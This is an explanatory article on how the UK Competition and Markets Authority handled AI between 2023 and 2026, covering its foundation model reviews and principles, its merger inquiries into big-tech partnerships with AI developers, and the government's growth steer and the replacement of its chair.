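# The UK Competition and Markets Authority and AI, 2023–2026: from reviews of foundation models to a growth mandate

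## The CMA and its reviews of foundation models, 2023–2024

Between 2023 and 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, changed its approach to artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, under chief executive Sarah Cardell, it warned that a few large technology firms could dominate the market for AI models, and examined several of those firms' deals with AI developers. In 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, and told the regulator to put growth and investment first.

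The CMA is an independent non-ministerial government department, so no minister runs it. But ministers issue a strategic steer, a non-binding statement of the priorities they expect the CMA to consider.

The CMA's tools differ in force. A market review like the one it held on AI is not binding. Staff gather evidence, publish findings and may make recommendations to government. Merger control is much stronger, since the CMA can block a deal or attach conditions to it if it finds the deal would substantially lessen competition. In a market investigation, independent panel members examine a whole sector and can order changes. More powers were on the way while the AI review ran. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), which was still a bill in April 2024, lets the CMA give a firm strategic market status (SMS) in a named digital activity and then set rules for its conduct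 there. It also lets the CMA enforce consumer law directly, with fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover.

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on very large amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the launch document for the CMA's review, dates the technology to 2018, when Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT appeared. Software breaks the training text into small units called tokens, and the model learns the statistical relationships between them. One model can power a chatbot, a coding assistant and a search engine, so a competition authority might care who controls the best ones.

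### The launch of the review, May 2023

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023. Two months earlier, a government white paper had asked regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. In the review's foreword, Cardell and Marcus Bokkerink, the chair whom ministers replaced in 2025, recalled the optimism that came with the internet and the smartphone. They wrote that the bursts of new companies that follow such technologies can end in concentrated market power unless the right conditions are in place.

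The CMA asked how firms compete to develop foundation models and what hinders new entrants; how the models might change competition in other markets, such as search and office software; and what risks consumers face, especially from false or misleading output. It left copyright, data protection, the alignment of advanced AI, online safety and effects on jobs to other regulators and the government. It also ruled out a detailed study of chip supply, though it had begun work on that subject within a year.

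To gather evidence, staff read existing research, sent short information requests to developers, suppliers and academics, and held meetings. They accepted written submissions until 2 June, and by September they had been in contact with more than 70 organisations and experts.

### The September 2023 report

The CMA published its findings on 18 September 2023, under the same title as the launch document. In the short version, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), it counted about 160 foundation models since 2018 and described four inputs needed to build one: computing power, data, expertise and money.

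Computing power was the scarcest input. Training a model often takes hundreds of specialised chips, and Nvidia was the main supplier. Most developers owned too little equipment, so they rented it from cloud companies or formed partnerships with them. The cost rose steeply with model size. One estimate put the computing bill for Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable values in which a model stores what it has learned), at $4 million, and the bill for the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG at $100 million. Data was still easy to get, since developers had trained popular models on text and images from the public web. Skilled researchers were in short supply, and developers needed money to pay for them and the other inputs.

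The CMA thought that whether the market stayed open to competition would depend on several unknowns. If free data ran out, firms with their own data would gain an advantage and independent developers would have to buy what they lacked. Synthetic data might fill the gap, but the CMA had heard that models trained on other models' output can deteriorate irreversibly, a problem known as model collapse. If larger models kept performing better, only rich firms and those with cloud partners could afford to develop the best ones, but many more firms could take part if smaller models proved good enough for most work. Established developers might keep their lead because they could spread their costs over more customers and learn from customer feedback, or later entrants might catch up by learning from the leaders' mistakes. Open models, whose trained parameters others can download and adapt, made it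 cheap to enter the market, but their owners could stop releasing them.

The best outcome in this range would have several independent developers competing at the frontier, some with open models and some with closed ones, and customers moving freely between them. In the worst, a handful of firms would hold the inputs, sell only closed models and set unfair terms. The CMA did not say which outcome was more likely. Businesses told it that switching between suppliers was fairly easy at the time.

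The regulator then proposed seven principles for firms. Cooley's *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023), a law firm's summary, treats accountability as the overarching principle. It applies access and diversity to the development of models, and choice and flexibility to their use in other markets. The definitions below paraphrase the CMA's press release of the same day, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, and the examples draw on the concerns and cases in the report.

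| Principle | What the CMA wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers | A chatbot misleads a customer, who cannot tell whether the retailer or the model's developer is responsible |
| Access | Developers can get the key inputs without unnecessary restrictions | Large companies go to the front of the queue for scarce computing clusters while a start-up waits |
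| Diversity | Open and closed business models both survive | A university team made the model Alpaca for $600 by building on a leaked copy of LLaMA |
| Choice | Businesses can decide how to use foundation models | Bloomberg built its own model; Duolingo bought access to someone else's |
| Flexibility | Customers can switch models or use several at once | An assistant has learned a user's writing style over years, and the user loses that by leaving unless the data can move too |
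| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | A powerful firm writes terms into a partnership that stop its partner from competing with it |
| Transparency | Consumers and businesses know the risks and limits of what models produce | A chatbot recommends a product without disclosing that the seller paid for the mention |

The principles created no new duties. Firms already had to obey competition and consumer law, and the CMA kept its existing powers in reserve. It also wrote that competition looked vibrant at some levels of the supply chain, that heavy regulation could keep newcomers out, and that it may be best to leave markets alone where they work well. So the CMA was cautious about intervening in AI well before ministers gave it a growth mandate.

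Lawyers noticed the CMA's restraint at the time. *Carrot beats stick*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, summed up the approach as guiding the market and forcing it only if necessary. It also suggested that the CMA had a political motive, to show Parliament that it could be trusted with the large powers in the digital markets bill.

### The April 2024 update

Seven months later, the CMA's tone had changed a great deal, though its principles had changed little. It published a short paper on 11 April 2024 and a technical report on 16 April. Before the technical report, staff had met more than 30 organisations to discuss the principles, held a workshop for 45 people from civil society and universities, and contacted about 20 organisations again for updates on the market.

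The CMA's technical report, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), reduced the seven principles to six by merging flexibility into choice, because both served the same aim. It also added references to partnerships, which the one-line definitions of September 2023 had not mentioned. Under the principles of access, diversity and choice, powerful partnerships and integrated firms should not reduce other firms' ability to compete, and under fair dealing, companies should not use such arrangements to shield themselves from competition.

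The CMA's shorter paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), explains the sharper tone. A few technology firms that already had market power elsewhere were now active at almost every stage, from computing and data through model development to the apps and devices people use to reach the models. The CMA argued that this gave the firms the ability to shape the new market, and that they had an incentive to do so because AI threatened to disrupt the search engines and office software they already profited from. It derived three linked risks from this.

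One concern was that firms controlling computing power, data or expertise would restrict other developers' access. A company might do so to stop a rival model from appearing, or to protect an older business such as search. A developer without enough chips cannot build the model that a new kind of search engine would need.

The CMA also saw a risk in how models reach their users. A firm that owns an operating system, a search engine or an office suite can preinstall its own model, bundle it with other products or make it work better than a rival's. Microsoft was already putting its Copilot assistant into Windows, Office and Bing. The CMA accepted that such integration can be useful and efficient, but saw that it could also reinforce itself. Exclusive access to a strong model improves a product, the better product brings in more user data, and the firm uses that data to improve the model.

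Partnerships were the remaining risk, and they connect the other two. A young developer needs chips and customers, and the firms that can supply both are in a strong position when they negotiate. They might use an investment to neutralise a possible competitor before anyone knows whether the threat is real. The CMA listed features that would worry it more:

- a partner with power over an important input
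- a highly capable model, or one likely to become so
- a partner with power in the markets where the model would be used
- influence by one partner over the other's development or deployment of models, particularly where the two exchange information and their incentives align

The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The count goes back to 2019 and includes any relationship that either side publicly called a partnership or collaboration, so a data licence or a listing in a cloud company's model catalogue could count alongside a multibillion-dollar investment. According to the technical report, most of the deals apparently did not involve a stake of 50% or more. The CMA also left Apple's AI investments off its map because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models. The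 count is good evidence that the six firms had ties throughout the industry, but only weak evidence that they controlled their partners.

Cardell presented these findings in Washington on 11 April, at the American Bar Association's spring meeting of competition lawyers. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase on AI*, she asked whether authorities could have responded faster to the rise of the large digital platforms. With hindsight, she thought they almost certainly could have, and she did not want to repeat the mistake. She said the CMA had been "curious" when it began its work on AI but now had "real concerns". She added that competition for AI researchers could leave challengers unable to hire, and that some arrangements over a company's staff might have much the same result as buying the company.

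Cardell went further on mergers than the principles did. She said some partnerships were so complex and opaque that the CMA might need its merger powers just to find out what they involved, and that firms might have designed some of them to avoid merger review. The CMA would therefore use those powers more, partly to learn which kinds of deal the law covered. She acknowledged that some deals might be harmless and that others might be harmful but fall outside merger law.

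Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again*, written the following week, called this a significant change of tone from the "guide not force" of 2023. The evidence had changed less than the tone. The CMA could point to more deals, more integration and continuing chip shortages, but its three risks still described what firms could do and might want to do, and it did not announce that any firm had broken the law.

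### Objections

Some of the firms and organisations that the CMA consulted thought the market was healthy, with many different developers at work, and said this would probably continue despite some consolidation. Model counts supported this view. More than 120 models had appeared between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the total above 330, and the new ones included 52 open-source models and 21 closed or limited ones. The CMA replied that many of the most capable open models came from the best-funded companies, so the open part of the market might still depend on them. It also noted that the French developer Mistral had released its first models openly and then put newer ones under paid licences. Both points are fair, and the number of models is a poor guide to how many independent firms can compete at the frontier.

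Mondaq's *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report*, a commentary on the 2023 findings, complained more specifically that the CMA had reported developers' worries about access to computing power without suggesting that any cloud company had refused to supply them or was likely to. The April 2024 papers added detail about scarcity but described no refusal either. Scarcity does seem to have been a problem. Open Loop, a policy programme run by Meta (one of the six firms), later listed access to computing power, data and skilled labour among the challenges for UK organisations. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) also blamed unclear overlaps between regulations for holding back the use of foundation models in the UK.

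Other critics thought the CMA was far too lenient. *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, by Cowen, Yakhno and Russell of the law firm Preiskel & Co, criticised the 2023 report for refusing to take a firm position. The three lawyers accepted that a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not improve merely because more people use it. But they expected OpenAI's newly announced marketplace for customised versions of its models to create the same kind of lock-in as older platforms, and cloud companies already owned the infrastructure that newcomers had to rent. They wanted measures to make firms share data and open their systems to rivals, and pointed out that a new generation of computer makers had benefited when American and European authorities made IBM open its mainframe interfaces. The CMA's principles could not impose such duties, and the tool best suited to doing so, an SMS designation,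 did not yet exist. A firm that ignored the principles faced no penalty unless it also broke the law.

### The next steps

In April 2024 the CMA announced plans for a paper on AI chips, research with other digital regulators on how consumers understand AI services, a joint statement with the data protection regulator, and a further update that autumn. Its market investigation into cloud services would consider the future effects of foundation models. It would also consider AI when choosing its first targets under the digital markets bill. Possible targets included computing, mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software. The most immediate work was on mergers. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models*, a law firm's note from that spring, lists preliminary inquiries into Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, Mistral AI and Inflection AI, and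 into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

The timetable on the review's official case page, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), ends with the technical report of 16 April 2024 and has no entry for an autumn update. The page now says only that the CMA may publish on AI "from time to time", and that its monitoring focuses on consumers, competition, and "investment, productivity and growth".

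## The merger inquiries into AI partnerships, 2023–2025

The CMA had already begun to use its merger powers more when Cardell promised in April 2024 to do so. Between December 2023 and March 2025 it examined five deals between large technology firms and AI developers. It found that one of them, Microsoft's arrangement with the start-up Inflection AI, was a merger under UK law, and cleared it after a phase 1 review. The other four did not qualify for review, so the CMA never ruled on whether they harmed competition.

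### The legal test in 2024

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can rule on a deal's effect on competition only if the deal is a relevant merger situation. The conditions below come from the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the first of the five decisions. Parliament has since changed the thresholds.

1. Two or more enterprises cease to be distinct, which means that they come under common ownership or control.
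2. Either the target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million, or the two firms together supply at least 25% of some good or service in the UK and the deal increases that share.
3. If the deal has already happened, no more than four months have passed since it took effect or since the material facts came out, whichever was later. The CMA can extend this deadline in some circumstances.

The CMA assesses the deal's effect on competition only after that. In phase 1 it looks for a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, and if it finds one, it can refer the deal for an in-depth phase 2 investigation.

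Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to significantly affect a company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. Next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, or legal control. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, an investor that moves up a level creates a new merger that the CMA can review. The CMA looks at votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts together, and no clear line separates a high degree of material influence from de facto control.

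Under the share of supply test, the CMA may choose any reasonable description of a product and any suitable measure of it, and the product need not correspond to an economic market. But both firms must supply the product, so a cloud company's large share of computing services does not count if the AI developer does not sell them too.

| Deal | Decision | Control | UK thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
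| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | Not decided | Did not qualify |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Microsoft acquired part of Inflection's business | Share of supply met, turnover not met | Cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Neither met | Did not qualify |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover not met, share of supply not decided | Did not qualify |
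| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | High material influence, no de facto control | Not decided | Did not qualify |

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection made foundation models and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, and the CMA understood that almost the whole team had moved. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, became head of Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, and enlarged an existing line of credit. It did not buy Inflection, which kept Pi and appointed new managers.

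Microsoft argued that this was recruitment. The UK Supreme Court had held in 2015, in a case about the ferry company SeaFrance, that merger control should not apply to a firm that merely obtains "bare assets", such as equipment and workers that it could have found separately on the open market. Microsoft pointed out that the staff had resigned one by one and that no job offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. It said it had taken the licence only so that nobody could sue its new employees for using what they knew. Inflection could still run Pi and license its technology to anyone.

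The CMA rejected this argument in its full decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so the target need not be a whole company. AI products quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep developing them, so the CMA saw the development team as the core of such a business. Microsoft had gained a group with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products at once. It could not have assembled such a group by recruiting individuals. Microsoft also made its job offers only after securing the waiver, which undermined the idea that the employees had made separate career choices.

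The CMA considered that the core team and its know-how would have been enough to meet the legal definition of an enterprise even without the licence. This broad reading of the law addressed Cardell's worry that firms could use staffing arrangements in place of takeovers. Microsoft was right that Inflection survived as a company, but this was a weak defence because the definition includes part of a business.

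The deal still had to meet either a turnover or a share-of-supply threshold. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA measured share of supply using the web traffic firm SimilarWeb's figures for UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of the visits, with Inflection's Pi contributing 0–5 percentage points. The CMA included OpenAI's ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019.

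Microsoft objected that employees have no market share and that Pi's users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA replied that Pi's traffic just before the deal was the best available measure of the business Microsoft had acquired. It accepted that the figures left out some smaller chatbots and visits through apps, but thought these gaps too small to change the result. That seems right, given that the combined share was so far above 25%. Crediting Microsoft with Pi's traffic was more debatable because Inflection still ran the service, and it is justified only if one accepts that the team was the business.

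The CMA then considered whether the loss of Inflection as a competitor might harm competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models for business customers. Among consumer chatbots, Pi was roughly as capable as many of its rivals and stood out for its emotional intelligence, but it had struggled to gain or keep users. Its small share was enough to bring the deal under merger law, but was also good evidence that the deal would hardly affect competition. Competitors did not see Pi as a serious threat and could copy its features if consumers came to value them. Inflection's plans for business customers were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had looked at its offer found anything that made it more attractive than established rivals' products. The CMA cleared the deal on both points.

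### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon's deal with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, involved far more money than most of the others, but the CMA's inquiry into it ended at an earlier step. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, in this case non-voting shares.

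Anthropic agreed to use Amazon as its main cloud provider and to train and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. It also promised to offer its models over the long term on Bedrock, Amazon's service for cloud customers to use AI models, and licensed them for Amazon's products. None of these arrangements was exclusive. Amazon also gained the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

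Amazon consistently denied that this amounted to material influence, and the CMA took no position. It noted that a computing or distribution contract can give a supplier influence if the developer comes to depend on it, and that consultation rights could in principle add to that influence. But all the legal conditions must be met, and the deal did not meet the second.

Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million threshold. The CMA also tried various ways of defining and measuring what Amazon and Anthropic both supplied, but none gave them a combined share of 25%. Amazon had no equivalent of ChatGPT to add to the total, as Microsoft had in the Inflection case. Neither threshold depended on the size of the investment, so Amazon's $4 billion deal fell outside merger control even though Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, a struggling start-up, fell within it.

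### Mistral and Google's stake in Anthropic

Microsoft's deal with Mistral was much smaller, and the CMA used it to explain how a contract might confer control. Microsoft had bought €15 million of a €120 million convertible bond issue, and its bonds would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto. Mistral had promised to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its main commercial models there, but it bought most of its computing power elsewhere and also sold its models through Amazon and others.

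The CMA asked whether the contracts made Mistral dependent on Microsoft. Exclusive terms or a need for Microsoft's consent to commercial decisions would have suggested that they did, but the CMA found no such dependency. A week earlier, the think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* (2024) had argued that the deal was not a relevant merger situation and that the CMA should not intervene. The law firm Weil thought the CMA's reasoning mattered more than the result, because the CMA had spent several years testing how far the concept of material influence extended in cases about minority shareholdings and was now applying it to contracts.

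The CMA applied the same approach to Google, which Alphabet owns. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt in Anthropic but had no seat on its board. Google had consultation rights, but other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar rights. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, but most of it was technical.

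The CMA therefore ruled out material influence, a question it had left open in the Amazon case two months earlier. It did not decide whether the share of supply test was met, but noted that Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading foundation models.

The case also supported Cardell's claim that the CMA might need merger powers just to learn what partnerships involved. Google's consultation rights came from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only through its inquiry into Amazon, on 18 April 2024, a week after Cardell's Washington speech.

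### Microsoft and OpenAI

The OpenAI inquiry was the first to open and the last to close. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $11 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and 2023 alone, announced that it had hired him and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days OpenAI took Altman back and replaced most of the board. On 8 December the CMA asked for comments because it suspected that Microsoft might now control OpenAI.

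The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI could examine only whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control, since only that change would have created a new merger. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft came to accept this during the inquiry. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its new agreements with OpenAI, and the CMA again decided not to investigate because it thought the level of control had not changed. By the time it opened the inquiry, it was too late to review the influence acquired in 2019.

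The evidence on Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was mixed. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, had been its exclusive supplier of computing power, and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property. The CMA found instances of Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft used them as leverage.

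Microsoft, however, learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also played an important part. It also thought Microsoft had no decisive say over the new board. OpenAI chose its own research and models. It had made a deal with Apple, and in October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, much of it from investors other than Microsoft.

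In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity with OpenAI and accepted a right of first refusal over new computing capacity. It also allowed OpenAI to build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a data centre venture with a planned initial investment of $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software.

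The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing power. The length of the inquiry therefore probably helped Microsoft, because OpenAI had been more dependent on it a year earlier. The decision does not show whether the CMA would have found de facto control at that point, because it covers only the position when the decision was made and omits much of the evidence as confidential.

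### Law or politics?

The campaign group Foxglove and several other organisations had urged the CMA to investigate the Microsoft and Amazon deals and potentially undo them. The CMA closed the OpenAI inquiry only weeks after ministers replaced its chair. Critics including Foxglove linked the closure to the changed political climate, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

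The order of events fits this reading poorly. Four of the five decisions came before January 2025, and the Mistral case closed only five weeks after Cardell spoke of her "real concerns". The dates are not conclusive, because political pressure can begin before a change of chair. But a regulator that wanted a reason to drop the case in 2024 could have accepted Microsoft's argument that hiring Inflection's staff was not a merger. The CMA rejected that argument and set a precedent that makes similar deals easier to review.

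The CMA launched its formal inquiry into the OpenAI partnership on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) shows the same one-day gap in May 2024. In both cases the CMA had gathered its evidence before launching the formal inquiry. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that European regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of the OpenAI partnership because it fell short of a takeover.

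Merger law explains most of the results, but the CMA's earlier choices had limited how it could use that law. If it had opened a case in 2019, it could at least have tested whether Microsoft's new influence over OpenAI, the lowest level of control the law recognises, brought the deal under merger law. The case might still have failed because OpenAI had no UK sales. By 2025 the CMA had to prove a higher level of control, which was a matter of judgement. Political pressure could have affected that judgement, but critics rely mainly on timing, and the CMA gave detailed reasons that fit its earlier decisions.

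Businesses complained instead about uncertainty. The CMA accepted that it is hard to say in general what counts as material influence, so a company could not easily tell whether an investment or a cloud contract would attract an inquiry. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) described the closure of the Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry as the end of "months of uncertainty" after about 14 months of scrutiny.

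Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, acknowledged the delay in remarks quoted in ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. He said that pace mattered to business confidence and investment, and blamed the "exceptionally extended" review on the partnership's complexity, its changing terms and both sides' wish for open discussion. After the Alphabet decision in November 2024, the East Anglian Daily Times had also quoted him as saying that the decision gave businesses and their investors "greater clarity".

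According to the BBC, Bamford also said that the OpenAI decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health" on competition, but that the CMA had to work within the limits set by Parliament. The CMA had ruled only on the partnership "in its current form", so it could look again if Microsoft's control increased.

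## The growth steer and the change of chair, 2025–2026

By the time the CMA closed the OpenAI inquiry in March 2025, ministers had been pressing it for five months to do more for economic growth. According to Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham’s premiership*, the change in policy began in October 2024, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer suggested to global investors that the CMA was not taking growth seriously enough. Labour's manifesto for that summer's election had given little sign of the change.

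In *The big growth reset in competition law*, the legal scholars Eben and Reader (2025) argue that the CMA's international reputation as an overzealous enforcer is largely unfounded, and that ministers took advantage of it. The CMA's record on AI supports the first claim, since it had not blocked or altered any of the partnerships it examined.

### The removal of Marcus Bokkerink

On 24 December 2024 Starmer, the chancellor Rachel Reeves and the business secretary Jonathan Reynolds wrote to the CMA. They asked for five measurable commitments for the coming year that would raise business confidence, improve the investment climate and support growth. The chair and chief executive answered on 13 January. Bokkerink and Cardell (2025), in *Response to correspondence from government*, offered to:

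- study markets on which the rest of the economy depends, such as infrastructure
- put the new digital markets regime into effect
- help public bodies detect bid-rigging, partly with AI tools
- advise ministers on their industrial strategy
- change how the CMA worked

Most of this was competition work the CMA already planned to do. Bokkerink and Cardell argued that such work was itself a growth policy, because gains in investment and productivity spread and last only where competition is effective. Their plans for AI stayed close to the 2023 principles. Ministers had asked for measurable commitments, but the CMA set no numerical targets for the first four actions and offered only to report on its progress.

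Bokkerink left eight days later. The UK government's press release of 21 January, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), said that Reynolds had "accepted" Bokkerink's resignation. It did not criticise him, and credited him with delivering all five of the priorities he had set himself. Macfarlanes wrote more bluntly that ministers had removed him, apparently because the CMA's growth proposals had not satisfied them.

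The announcement of Bokkerink's departure followed a meeting at which Reeves and Reynolds asked the heads of the main regulators to remove barriers to business. Reynolds said he wanted regulators "supercharging the economy with pro-business decisions". The Guardian reported at the time that the departure was meant as a signal to business leaders while the two ministers attended the Davos summit. Lawson (2026), a web developer, quotes that report in *CMA* and notes that Bokkerink had served only about two years of a five-year term.

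As he left, Bokkerink warned that the CMA must not become "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests". The MP Joshua Reynolds read those words to Bokkerink's successor, Doug Gurr, at a parliamentary hearing transcribed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026).

That successor, Doug Gurr, had worked at Amazon from 2011 to 2020. He ran its Chinese business from 2014 to 2016 and then its UK business for four years. He later became director of the Natural History Museum and kept that job while chairing the CMA for about 15 hours a week. Ministers cited his experience in the technology sector. Gurr said he wanted to help deliver investment and growth "in a framework of effective competition and consumer protection".

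### What ministers asked for

The government published a draft of its new strategic steer on 13 February 2025. That month Jonathan Reynolds said the CMA needed to be "less risk-adverse", according to a news report carried by Y94. The consultation received 41 responses from businesses, trade associations, charities and academics, according to the UK government's *Draft strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025). Officials described the respondents as broadly supportive.

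Ministers issued the UK government's final *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* on 15 May 2025. They called economic growth the "overriding national priority" and said the CMA's approach should "clearly, and unambiguously" reflect the need to attract international investment. They said that when choosing investigations or remedies, the CMA should consider whether an intervention supports growth and investment. It should also favour the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and concentrate on harms that particularly affect UK consumers and businesses.

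Ministers also wanted the CMA to consider the actions of authorities abroad and avoid duplicating their work where it effectively deals with the problem in the UK. This could justify leaving a global AI deal to regulators in Brussels or Washington, but it could also justify more action by the CMA. *Why the CMA must enforce the DMCCA*, an open letter from the campaign group Open Web Advocacy, cited the steer in urging the CMA to secure the benefits that the EU's Digital Markets Act had already brought to consumers and businesses there.

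Ministers told the CMA to use its new digital markets powers "independently, flexibly, proportionately and collaboratively". They acknowledged that markets built on emerging technology are hard to predict. Cardell had argued in 2024 for acting sooner, but ministers concluded that the CMA should take particular care to work with everyone involved, so that growth and innovation came first. They also asked it to help deliver the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to expand the UK's AI industry and its use of AI.

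Besides urging restraint, ministers used the steer to ask the CMA to tackle anti-competitive conduct as swiftly as possible and to deter poor corporate practices with its consumer powers. They promised to answer the recommendations from the CMA's market work within 90 days, and to accept them unless there were compelling policy reasons not to.

### What force the steer has

Ministers wrote that the CMA "must at all times properly and independently exercise its statutory functions", and a footnote places the steer within the four Acts of Parliament that govern the regulator. Hayter (2026), the official in charge of the CMA's digital markets work, described the steer in the speech *On track* as policy objectives to which the CMA should "have regard". The steer therefore cannot change the legal test for a merger or instruct the CMA to clear a particular deal.

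The steer can influence what the CMA chooses to examine. This matters for AI because no law obliged the CMA to review foundation models in 2023. If it followed the steer closely, the CMA could decide that a second review was a poor use of its time, and companies would have no adverse decision to dispute.

Ministers gave themselves ways to check whether the CMA was following the steer. The CMA must explain in its annual report how it has applied the steer, and publish regular feedback from businesses and consumers on matters such as its commercial awareness. Ministers also choose the chair, and after January 2025 that power probably influenced the CMA more than anything in the steer.

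### The 4Ps

The CMA welcomed the new direction. Its *Annual Plan 2025 to 2026* said that the draft steer reinforced the importance of a strong, independent regime while placing it "squarely in the context of the growth mission". The CMA's main practical response was the 4Ps: pace, predictability, proportionality and process.

Cardell had already begun to apply the 4Ps to mergers. In early 2025 she extended them to digital markets in a speech to the trade body techUK, the CMA's *Promoting competition and protecting consumers in the digital age*. A note by the law firm RPC, *New regulatory roadmap for UK digital markets announced by CMA*, reports that she promised "roadmaps" to tell firms in advance which interventions the CMA might consider, and said the CMA would prioritise actions with a clear UK impact.

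Pace meant faster decisions, with targets and published figures on how long decisions took. Proportionality, as Hayter later defined it, means intervening only where the benefits outweigh the costs. On process, Gurr told MPs that businesses had complained they were "not quite sure what the process is", and the CMA responded with more direct contact.

Much of this predated Gurr's appointment. In their January letter, Bokkerink and Cardell had already promised to run the digital markets regime in a "proportionate and predictable way – moving at pace, whilst ensuring a fair process". They had also announced the Growth and Investment Council, a forum for business groups and investors that Gurr later cited as an example of better engagement. Eben and Reader suggest that the government's intervention coincided with a rethinking of the 4Ps on a larger scale. That fits the evidence, because the ideas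 came from the CMA and political pressure helped turn them into its main programme. In *Our Strategy 2026 to 2029*, the CMA undertook to embed them in all areas of its work.

The CMA did not accept that any of this had taken away its independence. In *Delivering impact in times of change*, a 2025 speech to an international audience, it said that statute protects its decisions in individual cases but that it should not work "in a vacuum, insulated from wider government policy". Gurr made a similar defence in the CMA's *Competition for growth*, promising that it would still block anti-competitive deals that had no effective remedy.

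### Does growth mean deregulation?

In February 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, named Gurr as his preferred candidate for a full five-year term. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which could not veto the appointment, questioned Gurr on 24 February and put most of the main objections to him.

Sarah Edwards asked whether "pro-business" could be a euphemism for deregulation. Gurr replied that the same rules can affect businesses very differently depending on how a regulator applies them, and that quicker decisions would help without loosening the law. Yuan Yang asked whether he was confusing predictable regulation with less enforcement. He said he was not, and that consumer protection in particular needed more work.

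The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked what would happen if a large investment also made a market more concentrated. Gurr called this a "constrained optimisation problem". He said the CMA should seek as much business investment as possible within two absolute limits: no reduction in competition and no harm to consumers.

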